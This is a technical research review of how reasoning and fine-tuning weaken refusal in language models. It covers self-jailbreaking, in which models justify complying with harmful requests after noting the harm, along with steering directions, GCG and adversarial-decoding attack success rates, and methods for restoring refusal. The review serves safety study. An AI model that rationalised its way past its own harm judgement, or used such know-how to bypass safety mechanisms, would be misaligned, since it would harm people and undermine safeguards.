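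That leaves the long written reasoning as a likely cause. Yan and colleagues also report that misalignment can emerge when training or prompting strengthens reasoning, particularly with certain patterns of reasoning. A direct test would be to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 1,000 problems and solutions with the reasoning removed. If the model still refused harmful requests, the reasoning rather than the problems would be responsible for s1.1-7B's compliance.

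### How often models argue themselves into complying

Yong and Bach used GPT-5 to find the self-jailbreaking sentences. They first tested it on 250 chains of thought they had labelled by hand. It found 93% of the chains that contained such a sentence, and 94% of the chains it flagged did contain one.

In each of the nine models, between 20% and 60% of the harmful answers followed a chain with at least one of these sentences, so at least 40% came without any visible justification. The authors acknowledge that self-jailbreaking explains only part of the loss of safety.

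In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model had also written that the request was harmful or illegal. This figure is partly circular, because the instructions to GPT-5 defined self-jailbreaking as something a model does when it clearly understands the harm. In a separate check, reasoning models labeled the StrongReject requests "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time when asked to classify them as safe or unsafe. All the requests were harmful, though, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

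Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, studied the same behaviour independently and found it more often. They used 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, and had one language model judge whether the reasoning identified a risk and another judge whether the answer was harmful. Nearly 80% of the unsafe answers they analysed came after the model had identified the risk, and for DeepSeek-R1 the figure was 93.7%. Their figures are higher mostly because they started from any case where a model noticed a risk and answered harmfully anyway, whereas Yong and Bach required a sentence that argued for answering.

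Mao and colleagues also sorted the cases by type in five models. In 37% to 41% of cases, the model reinterpreted the request as innocent. In 57% to 59%, it answered on the grounds that a warning would be enough. A model that adds a warning still treats the request as dangerous, so most of the cases do not look like a changed assessment of harm.

### Measuring compliance and perceived harm

Yong and Bach measured two directions to see what happens inside s1.1-7B. For the compliance direction, they gave the Qwen chat model 100 questions from XSTest under pairs of opposite instructions, one to always help and the other to always decline. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each reply and subtracted the "decline" average from the "help" average. The result is roughly a refusal direction with its sign reversed.

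For the perceived harmfulness direction, the researchers asked the model to classify the questions and instructed it to call them all unsafe or all safe. In both cases, they kept only the replies that followed the instructions. One weakness is that the harmfulness direction may partly track saying "unsafe" rather than judging something to be unsafe, because the model was told which verdict to give.

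The two directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. They also had different effects in a test like the one Zhao and colleagues used to separate harmfulness from refusal. When asked to classify a harmful request, the model declined to help if steered away from compliance, but called the request safe if steered away from perceived harmfulness.

To follow the reasoning, the authors took the activation *h* at the last token of each sentence and projected it onto the direction *v* at every layer *l*:

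score at layer *l* = (*h*ₗ · *v*ₗ) / ‖*V*‖

*V* is all the layers' direction vectors joined into one vector, and ‖*V*‖ is its length. The effect of a sentence is the score after it minus the score before it, averaged over the layers.

Suppose a model has two layers with directions (3, 0) and (0, 4), which have length 5 when joined together. If the activations before a sentence are (2, 1) and (1, 2), the scores are 6/5 = 1.2 and 8/5 = 1.6. If both activations are (1, 1) after the sentence, the scores are 0.6 and 0.8. They have fallen by 0.6 and 0.8, so the sentence's effect is the average change, −0.7.

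Both directions came from the Qwen chat model, because it followed the contrasting instructions better than s1.1-7B did. Applying them to s1.1-7B is therefore forward transfer.

### More compliant before any reasoning

At the last token of the prompt, before any thinking, the Qwen model's compliance score on StrongReject was strongly negative. The score of s1.1-7B was much higher, and the gap appeared in the later layers. Yong and Bach describe the s1.1-7B score as strongly positive, but the scale of their plot appears to run from −40 to 0, so it is safer to conclude that training removed much of the Qwen model's tendency to refuse.

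Even that could be partly an effect of format, like the drop at the first thinking token in *First Token Matters*. At this position the Qwen model is about to write the first word of a refusal, while s1.1-7B is about to start thinking.

### Replacing the sentence

In one 26-sentence chain, Yong and Bach found that perceived harm fell and compliance rose as the model justified itself. To test whether the justifying sentences caused this, they stopped the model at each one and had it write a new sentence until GPT-5 no longer counted the result as self-jailbreaking, keeping all the earlier text the same. The table gives the average changes over 102 hand-annotated cases.

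| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original, self-jailbreaking | +3.1 ± 0.8 | −2.9 ± 0.4 |
| Regenerated, not self-jailbreaking | −0.2 ± 0.7 | +0.1 ± 0.5 |

The pattern held for all six kinds of justification that the authors distinguished. (Their discussion of the single chain describes the harm scores as becoming "less negative", which would be a rise, but the steering results below fit the signs in the table.)

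This well-designed comparison shows that the content of the sentence changes the projections. It does not show that the sentence changes the answer, because it covers only the scores right after each sentence, not how often the model went on to refuse. Ri and colleagues did measure the answers in four other models, where most such turns in the text had no significant effect. The s1 models may be different, since the probes that Chan, Yong and Bach trained suggest that these models' outcomes remain undecided for longer.

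Without steering, s1.1-7B followed a self-jailbreaking sentence with an accurate outline of what the user had asked for about 90% of the time. Adding the perceived harmfulness direction at every layer, starting after that sentence, made the model refuse more often, and stronger steering produced more refusals. Steering against compliance also increased refusals.

So a direction measured in the chat model still affects refusal after reasoning training, and whatever turns high perceived harm into a refusal still works in s1.1-7B. The experiment is weaker evidence about why the model complied, because adding a harmfulness direction can make a model refuse even harmless requests. Yong and Bach also tried setting the strength at each layer to offset the measured harm score. This tests their explanation better, but they give only one example of it working.

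### Does the assessment of harm change?

If Yong and Bach are right, s1.1-7B complies with harmful requests because its judgement that they are harmful weakens as it reasons. Suppressing refusal would instead leave that judgement intact and block its effect.

The projections support this only in part. The level of the harm score is hard to interpret because it depends on which tokens were used to build the direction. StrongReject requests scored as safe in both s1.1-7B and its parent when the direction came from reply tokens, but as clearly harmful when it came from prompt tokens. The changes during reasoning are more trustworthy, since the scores from both directions fell at similar points in the one reasoning chain where they were compared.

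A fall in the harm score could still occur without a change in the model's view of the request. A sentence that suggests an innocent purpose is itself about something innocent, and the activation at its last token will partly reflect that. The regenerated sentences lacked this content, so they would not lower the score even if the model's view of the request stayed the same throughout. Yong and Bach could check this by having the Qwen chat model read the same chains. If its harm score fell just as much, the fall would reflect how these models process such text, and reasoning training would not have created it. They found that self-jailbreaking sentences weakened refusals in Qwen, Gemma and Llama chat models that read them along with the request, so reasoning models are not the only ones sensitive to a justification.

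Reasoning also cannot change the activations at the request, because in models of this kind the activation at a token depends only on that token and the text before it. Later tokens can still draw on those activations. Harmless fine-tuning left the harmfulness reading at the request intact in Cao and colleagues' chat models, and the reading also survived in 15 versions of the distilled Llama, where their probe kept 101% to 104% of its original separation. s1.1-7B could therefore have a high harmfulness reading at the request and a lower one at its latest sentence, and its answer would then depend on which has more influence.

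The model's output is also mixed evidence about whether it revised its assessment of the request. In the chain analysed sentence by sentence, the final answer first calls the request illegal and unethical, then complies. Measured perceived harm had fallen, but the model could still state the harm. The warnings that Mao and colleagues counted are similar. One simple experiment would be to repeat the safe-or-unsafe question at the end of a self-jailbreaking chain. If the model had really revised its assessment, it should now answer "safe".

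Later papers have examined parts of this account but have not settled it. *DataShield* (2026) measures similar directions for ordinary instruction data and hypothesises that harmless fine-tuning weakens safety mainly by making models more compliant overall. *HarmThoughts* (2026) labels each sentence in harmful reasoning by its role in moving towards or away from compliance. Researchers could use those labels to test whether perceived harm falls only when a model gives a justification, or whenever it starts planning its answer.

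### Fifty safety examples

As a remedy, Yong and Bach retrained the Qwen chat model on the same 1,000 problems plus 50 examples from STAR-1, whose reasoning checks each request against written safety policies. They did the same with Llama 3 8B. The table shows the share of harmful answers.

| Model | StrongReject | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 80.2% | 90.7% |
| s1.1-7B with 50 safety examples | 4.9% | 19.7% |
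| Llama 3 8B trained on s1 data | 81.7% | 94.1% |
| Llama 3 8B with 50 safety examples | 8.1% | 24.6% |

The retrained s1.1-7B did as well as before on mathematics and science questions. The paper does not report how often the model refused harmless requests, and STAR-1 training can increase such refusals. When Ri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on STAR-1, its refusals of harmless prompts rose from 6.0% to 45.5%.

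About 37% of the retrained model's safe answers still followed a chain with self-jailbreaking sentences, so these sentences are not enough to produce compliance. The model's compliance score at the end of the prompt had fallen, and Yong and Bach conclude that a less compliant model can refuse despite its own justifications. The general rise in compliance therefore seems more important than the fall in perceived harm within a chain. Yong and Bach did not report whether perceived harm still falls in the chains that end in safe answers. If it does, the fall cannot determine whether the model complies.

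## Restoring refusal in models whose later training weakened it

Fifty safety examples were enough to restore refusal in s1.1-7B, and 700 selected examples had much the same effect on two distilled DeepSeek models. Researchers often take such results as evidence that the refusal mechanism persisted. They argue that if a small change that teaches the model little brings refusal back, most of the mechanism must have been present throughout. The strength of this argument depends on what the change contained and whether it would have worked as well in a model that never had the mechanism.

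### Why quick relearning is weak evidence

Several papers report that a few safety examples can restore refusal. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), ten safety examples brought compliance with harmful requests back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless samples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports recovery with a single refusal example, even in models fine-tuned on harmful data, although the researchers picked that example as the best of 10,000 candidates.

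The weight of such a result can be written as a ratio:

strength of evidence = *P*(quick recovery | mechanism kept) / *P*(quick recovery | mechanism erased)

If the two probabilities were 0.95 and 0.90, the ratio would be about 1.06, and quick recovery would be almost no evidence of persistence. If the second were 0.10, the ratio would be 9.5.

Refusal could well recover quickly even if later training had wiped out everything chat training added. The model would still have what it learned in pretraining, which in many base models includes a readable difference between harmful and harmless requests and a habit of continuing a refusal once it has begun. A few examples might be enough to connect the two. Researchers could check this by giving the same ten examples to the original base model. If it learned to refuse just as fast, the quick recovery would not be evidence that anything from chat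 training had survived.

Similar behaviour after the repair also does not establish whether the repair restored the original mechanism or taught the model a new one. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) repaired a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared how well the repaired and original models predicted each text in a test set. On harmful texts, the correlation between the two models' errors reached 0.996 after three steps. The paper takes this as evidence that the original safety properties remain "geometrically accessible", but a newly learned mechanism could produce the same pattern of errors.

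Restoring refusal without refusal examples is better evidence that it persisted. When removing part of a network makes it refuse, as when Yin and colleagues removed attention heads, the refusals must come from the remaining weights. Changing the prompt is a weaker test, because a prompt can also bring out refusals that chat training never taught, as it did in the Pythia base model. *When Safety Routing Breaks* found that a fixed prefix containing no safety knowledge partly restored refusal without changing the weights.

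### SafeReAct: removing reasoning weights

Li, Si and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* that reasoning training leaves safety mechanisms in place but masks them with overactive reasoning. They designed their repair method, SafeReAct, to restore these mechanisms without showing the model any refusals to imitate.

The researchers first tested three published methods of adding safety text to the prompt. These lowered the distilled Llama 8B's rate of harmful outputs on JailbreakBench from 33% to between 17% and 27%, and the distilled Qwen 7B's from 45% to between 23% and 34%. But accuracy on the GSM8K word problems fell by 5 to 13 percentage points, so the researchers suspected that reasoning and safety were competing.

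To test this, they removed weights that mattered for reasoning but not for safety. They scored each weight *w* by its size and the strength of the input it acts on:

score = |*w*| × ‖*x*‖

A weight of 0.5 with an input of strength 4 scores higher (0.5 × 4 = 2) than a weight of 1 with an input of strength 1 (1 × 1 = 1). The researchers computed the scores separately on the s1 reasoning problems and on safety data built from AdvBench. They then removed the weights that ranked in the top 40% for reasoning but not in the top 30% for safety. In a model with ten weights, if weights 1 to 4 ranked highest for reasoning and weights 1, 2 and 5 for safety, they would remove weights 3 and 4.

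Removing these weights clearly reduced harmful outputs in both distilled models, while removing a random 20% of weights did not. This is the paper's most direct evidence that something was masked, because the researchers had not yet trained either model.

The random control is not quite a fair match, because the targeted removal could do much more damage. It takes out between 10% and 40% of the weights, depending on how far the two sets overlap, and all of them are among the most important for reasoning. Llama Guard 3, the classifier that judged the outputs, detects harmful content, so a model too damaged to give a useful answer would also look safer. A better test would remove weights equally important for some other skill, such as translation, and count actual refusals. The choice of which weights to spare also used information about safety, and the researchers tuned the two percentages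 on JailbreakBench, which was also one of their test sets.

### Training towards the pruned model

The pruned model has lost much of its ability to reason, so Li and colleagues used it only as a target. They trained the full model so that its activations on harmful requests would match the pruned model's activations on the same requests. The loss has two parts:

*L* = *α*(1 − *t*/2*T*) × *L*(align) + *α*(*t*/2*T*) × *L*(retain)

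*L*(align) is the distance to the pruned model's activations on harmful requests, and *L*(retain) is the distance to the original model's activations on ordinary reasoning problems. *t* is the current step and *T* is the total number of steps. Training therefore starts with all the weight on *L*(align) and ends with equal weight on both terms.

The harmful requests came from HarmBench, without replies. For the reasoning models, the ordinary problems came from LIMO, a set of about 1,000 examples with long written reasoning. Training took 300 steps, changed only small LoRA weights, and matched activations at every fifth layer.

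The table shows results before and after SafeReAct. The ability test is GSM8K for the reasoning models and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, for the medical model.

| Model | Started from | Harmful outputs, JailbreakBench | Harmful outputs, AdvBench | Ability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Llama 8B | Base model | 33% → 0% | 29% → 1% | 88% → 87% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | Base model for mathematics | 45% → 1% | 29% → 0% | 92% → 91% |
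| Distilled Qwen 14B | Base model | 23% → 0% | 21% → 1% | 94% → 94% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | Base model | 27% → 3% | Not reported | Not reported |
| OpenThinker-7B | Chat model | 43% → 0% | 28% → 0% | 93% → 91% |
| Llama-3-8B-UltraMedical | Base model | 66% → 6% | Not reported | 77% → 74% |
| Finance-Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | Chat model | 47% → 3% | 16% → 2% | Not reported |

In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, harmful outputs on JailbreakBench fell from 23% to 2%. The four smaller reasoning models also lost no more than two points on a second mathematics test. The researchers ran each experiment once, so small differences mean little, but the drops in harmful outputs are too large to be noise.

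SafeReAct seems to have caused little over-refusal. On the harmless prompts in XSTest, refusals rose from 2–3% to 3–4% across the four models tested. However, the researchers counted refusals by matching stock phrases. This method misses many of the distilled Llama's refusals, so the true rate could be noticeably higher.

Two other repair methods did worse. Circuit-Breaker, which pushes activations on harmful requests away from their original values, helped the distilled Llama but left the distilled Qwen 7B at 47% on JailbreakBench. So disturbing the activations is not enough, and the pruned model's activations seem to contain something useful. SafeChain, which trains on about 50,000 safe replies with written reasoning, left the distilled Llama at 27% and cut its GSM8K score from 88% to 63%. Li and colleagues think their method does better because its target comes from the model itself. But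 training on STAR-1 worked about as well in the distilled Llama 8B and Qwen 7B, so SafeChain may simply be a weak baseline.

### Reactivated or installed

The training target reflected both the model's own hidden mechanism and an added safety reminder. When Li and colleagues recorded the pruned model's activations, they added a sentence to each request reminding the model not to produce harmful or misleading content. The full model never saw that sentence in training, so it may have learned to act as if every harmful request came with a reminder. If so, SafeReAct would have built a safety instruction into the weights, relying on the model's general ability to follow instructions. Training one version without the reminder and another without the pruning would show which of them matters.

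A larger problem is that it's unclear what "original" safety means for most of these models. All four distilled models in the table started from base models, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, and Tsinghua C3I Lab trained its medical model from the Llama 3 8B base model. So none of the five had refusal behavior from chat training for later training to mask. Anything SafeReAct recovered in them must have come from pretraining or the later training, for example refusals written by DeepSeek-R1.

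Li and colleagues partly acknowledge this, since they describe the distilled models as not having been trained from safety-aligned ones, but they still write of restoring the models' original safety mechanisms. Those mechanisms could have been learned in pretraining, which would fit the evidence that some base models already refuse. But SafeReAct worked about as well in these models as in OpenThinker-7B and the finance model, which started from chat models, so its success cannot show that a chat model's refusal mechanism survived.

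OpenThinker-7B is the best model to follow up because it was trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose refusal direction researchers can measure. They could ablate that direction in OpenThinker after SafeReAct restores its refusals. If the model then stopped refusing, it would be using Qwen's direction. Otherwise, SafeReAct would probably have given it another way to refuse.

### Putting an earlier refusal direction back

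Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) work explicitly with refusal directions in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*. They studied versions of Llama-2-7b-chat that other developers had fine-tuned on medical, legal or financial text, and medical and financial versions of Gemma 2 9B's chat model. They call the starting model the "base model", but it is always a chat model that already refused harmful requests.

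The refusal direction in each model was found with the method of Arditi and colleagues, which picks the best candidate across layers and token positions. In Llama, the best layer moved from 14 to 13 after medical fine-tuning and to 12 after legal or financial fine-tuning. The best token position also moved in the medical and financial versions, from the last token of the prompt to the fifth from the end.

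The researchers then edited the fine-tuned model's weights without training. If *W* is a matrix that writes to the activations and *r* is a refusal direction, the simplest version of the edit is:

*W′* = *W* + *α r r*ᵀ*W*

This edit adds a vector along *r* in proportion to the output's existing component in that direction, whereas ordinary addition adds the same vector to every activation. Suppose *r* = (3, 4), *α* = 0.01 and the matrix's original output is (2, 1). The dot product of *r* with that output is 10, so the edit adds 0.01 × 10 × (3, 4) = (0.3, 0.4). The new output is (2.3, 1.4), whose dot product with *r* is 12.5. An output of (4, −3) does not change, because it is perpendicular to *r*.

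The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded against the medical Llama. GCG is an automated attack that searches for text to append to a request, and adversarial decoding manipulates how the model picks its next words.

| Direction and layer of the edit | Plain requests | Adversarial decoding, with template | Adversarial decoding, no template | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0 | 1.4 | 18.4 | 31 |
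| Old direction, new layer (13) | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 | 4 |
| Old direction, old layer (14) | 1.0 | 3.2 | 11.6 | 20 |
| New direction, new layer | 0 | 2.0 | 16.4 | 25 |
| New direction, old layer | 1.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 27 |
| Difference of the two, new layer | 3.0 | 8.0 | 13.6 | 4 |
| Difference of the two, old layer | 1.0 | 4.6 | 14.4 | 18 |

Using the old direction at the new layer gave the best results overall. It cut GCG's success rate from 31% to 4%. Adversarial decoding's success rate fell from 18.4% to 10.8% without the chat template but rose slightly with it, from 1.4% to 2.8%.

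The first column shows that the medical model refused every plain harmful request before the edit. The edit therefore restored resistance to attacks rather than refusal itself, which limits the experiment as evidence about lost refusal. The study also did not test a random direction for comparison. Using the difference between the old and new directions worked as well against GCG as using the old direction, but it made the model worse on plain requests, so a lower GCG score is not a reliable sign that the refusal mechanism was restored.

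The financial version of Gemma is better evidence, because it had lost some ordinary refusals. For the main experiments, Chhabra and colleagues limited the edit to the part of the weight matrix most active on harmful requests. In the financial model, this edit reduced success from 21% to 0% on plain requests and from 72% to 7% on harmful requests about finance. The model's refusal direction had stayed at layer 31, and only its token position had changed.

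### What a change of layer would mean

In the medical Llama, the old refusal direction worked better than the new one. If fine-tuning had moved refusal to a different place and a different direction, the old direction should have stopped working. The later layers evidently still respond to it, even though the procedure now finds refusal one layer earlier.

The one-layer shift may not reflect a real change, because neighbouring layers carry much the same signal. The researchers chose among many candidates using only 32 harmful and 32 harmless validation prompts, and with a different sample they might have chosen layer 14 again. Repeating the selection on resampled prompts in both models would show how much the chosen layer varies when only the prompts change.

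The new direction may also be a worse measure of refusal. It comes from the fifth token from the end, closer to the request, where activations tend to reflect whether the request is harmful more than whether the model will refuse. Its poor performance therefore doesn't necessarily mean that fine-tuning damaged the direction.

Chhabra and colleagues looked for the cause of the weaker signal and found that layer 13 added about a quarter less along each direction in the medical model than in the original chat model. Almost none of the loss came from that layer's weights. Earlier layers were giving it weaker inputs, and the edit compensated by amplifying what was left. On this account, fine-tuning weakened the signal, but the part of the network that converts it into a refusal still works.

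The proportional edit uses the original chat model's direction, but it can only amplify a signal that the fine-tuned model already produces, so it is unlikely to create a wholly new mechanism. The false refusal rates support this. Adding a constant refusal vector raised refusals of harmless instructions by 89 to 99 percentage points across the five fine-tuned models, whereas the proportional edit changed them by between −0.8 and +1.3 points. The proportional edit could not have affected harmful and harmless requests so differently unless the fine-tuned models still produced different signals for them. However, the harmless instructions were everyday ones, and borderline requests would be a harder test.

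Even so, the part of refusal that survives fine-tuning may not come from chat training. The Qwen and Gemma base models also refused when researchers added the refusal directions from their chat models. A model that still responds to the direction after fine-tuning may therefore have kept only what it learned in pretraining.

### A persona that blocks refusal

A strong refusal signal can also have no effect because something later in the network blocks it. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, deliberately caused this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They computed a "compliant persona" direction by comparing activations under instructions to be forthcoming with those under instructions to be evasive. They added this direction at layer 20 while the models answered the 313 harmful requests in StrongReject, then tried to restore refusal.

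| Intervention | Llama refusals | Qwen refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Persona, with refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Persona, with refusal direction added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Persona, then persona direction ablated at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Persona, then persona direction ablated at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
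| Persona, then persona direction ablated at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Persona, then random direction ablated at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes refusal, but the persona acts as a gate that stops it from reaching the answer. The recovery to 96.8% in Llama, which they emphasise, is close to automatic, because ablating the persona direction at the layer where they had just added it undoes the addition. Ablating it at layer 18 had no such effect, as expected, because they added the persona vector at a later layer.

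Ablating the persona vector at layer 22, after it had passed through two more layers, still brought Llama's refusals back to 86%. The information needed to refuse was therefore still present while the persona was preventing refusal. By layer 24, ablation recovered only about half of the refusals, so much of the persona's effect on refusal had apparently already occurred.

The results of adding the refusal direction at layer 14 are harder to interpret. In Llama, the paper classifies 96% of the replies in this condition as harmful bypasses, yet a judge scoring their harmful information gave an average of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 3. The replies did not count as refusals under the stock-phrase test, but they hardly answered the requests either. Early addition may therefore have failed more because it broke the model's output than because a later layer gates refusal.

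The persona vector may also cancel the refusal signal directly. The persona and refusal directions have a cosine of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, which Zhong and Li describe as nearly perpendicular. But they added the persona vector at three times a reference length, so in Llama it also subtracted about 0.54 of that length along the refusal direction. Whether this is enough to cancel refusal depends on how strong the original signal was. The overlap is not surprising, because some of the evasive instructions told the model to refuse. Researchers could remove the part of the persona vector that lies along the refusal direction, then test whether adding the rest still blocks refusal.

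The ablation in the layer 22 result could not have created refusal anew, because ablation only removes something and the random control had no effect. However, these chat models already refused before the researchers added the persona by hand. The experiment therefore shows how a working refusal signal could have no effect, but not that later training ever causes this.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is also the parent of s1.1-7B, which scored higher than its parent on the compliance direction. That direction was built in much the same way as Zhong and Li's persona direction. As a direct test, researchers could ablate the persona direction in s1.1-7B at the same late layers, with a random direction as a control. If the model went back to refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, reasoning training would have masked its refusal, and ablation would have restored it without showing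 the model any examples of refusal.
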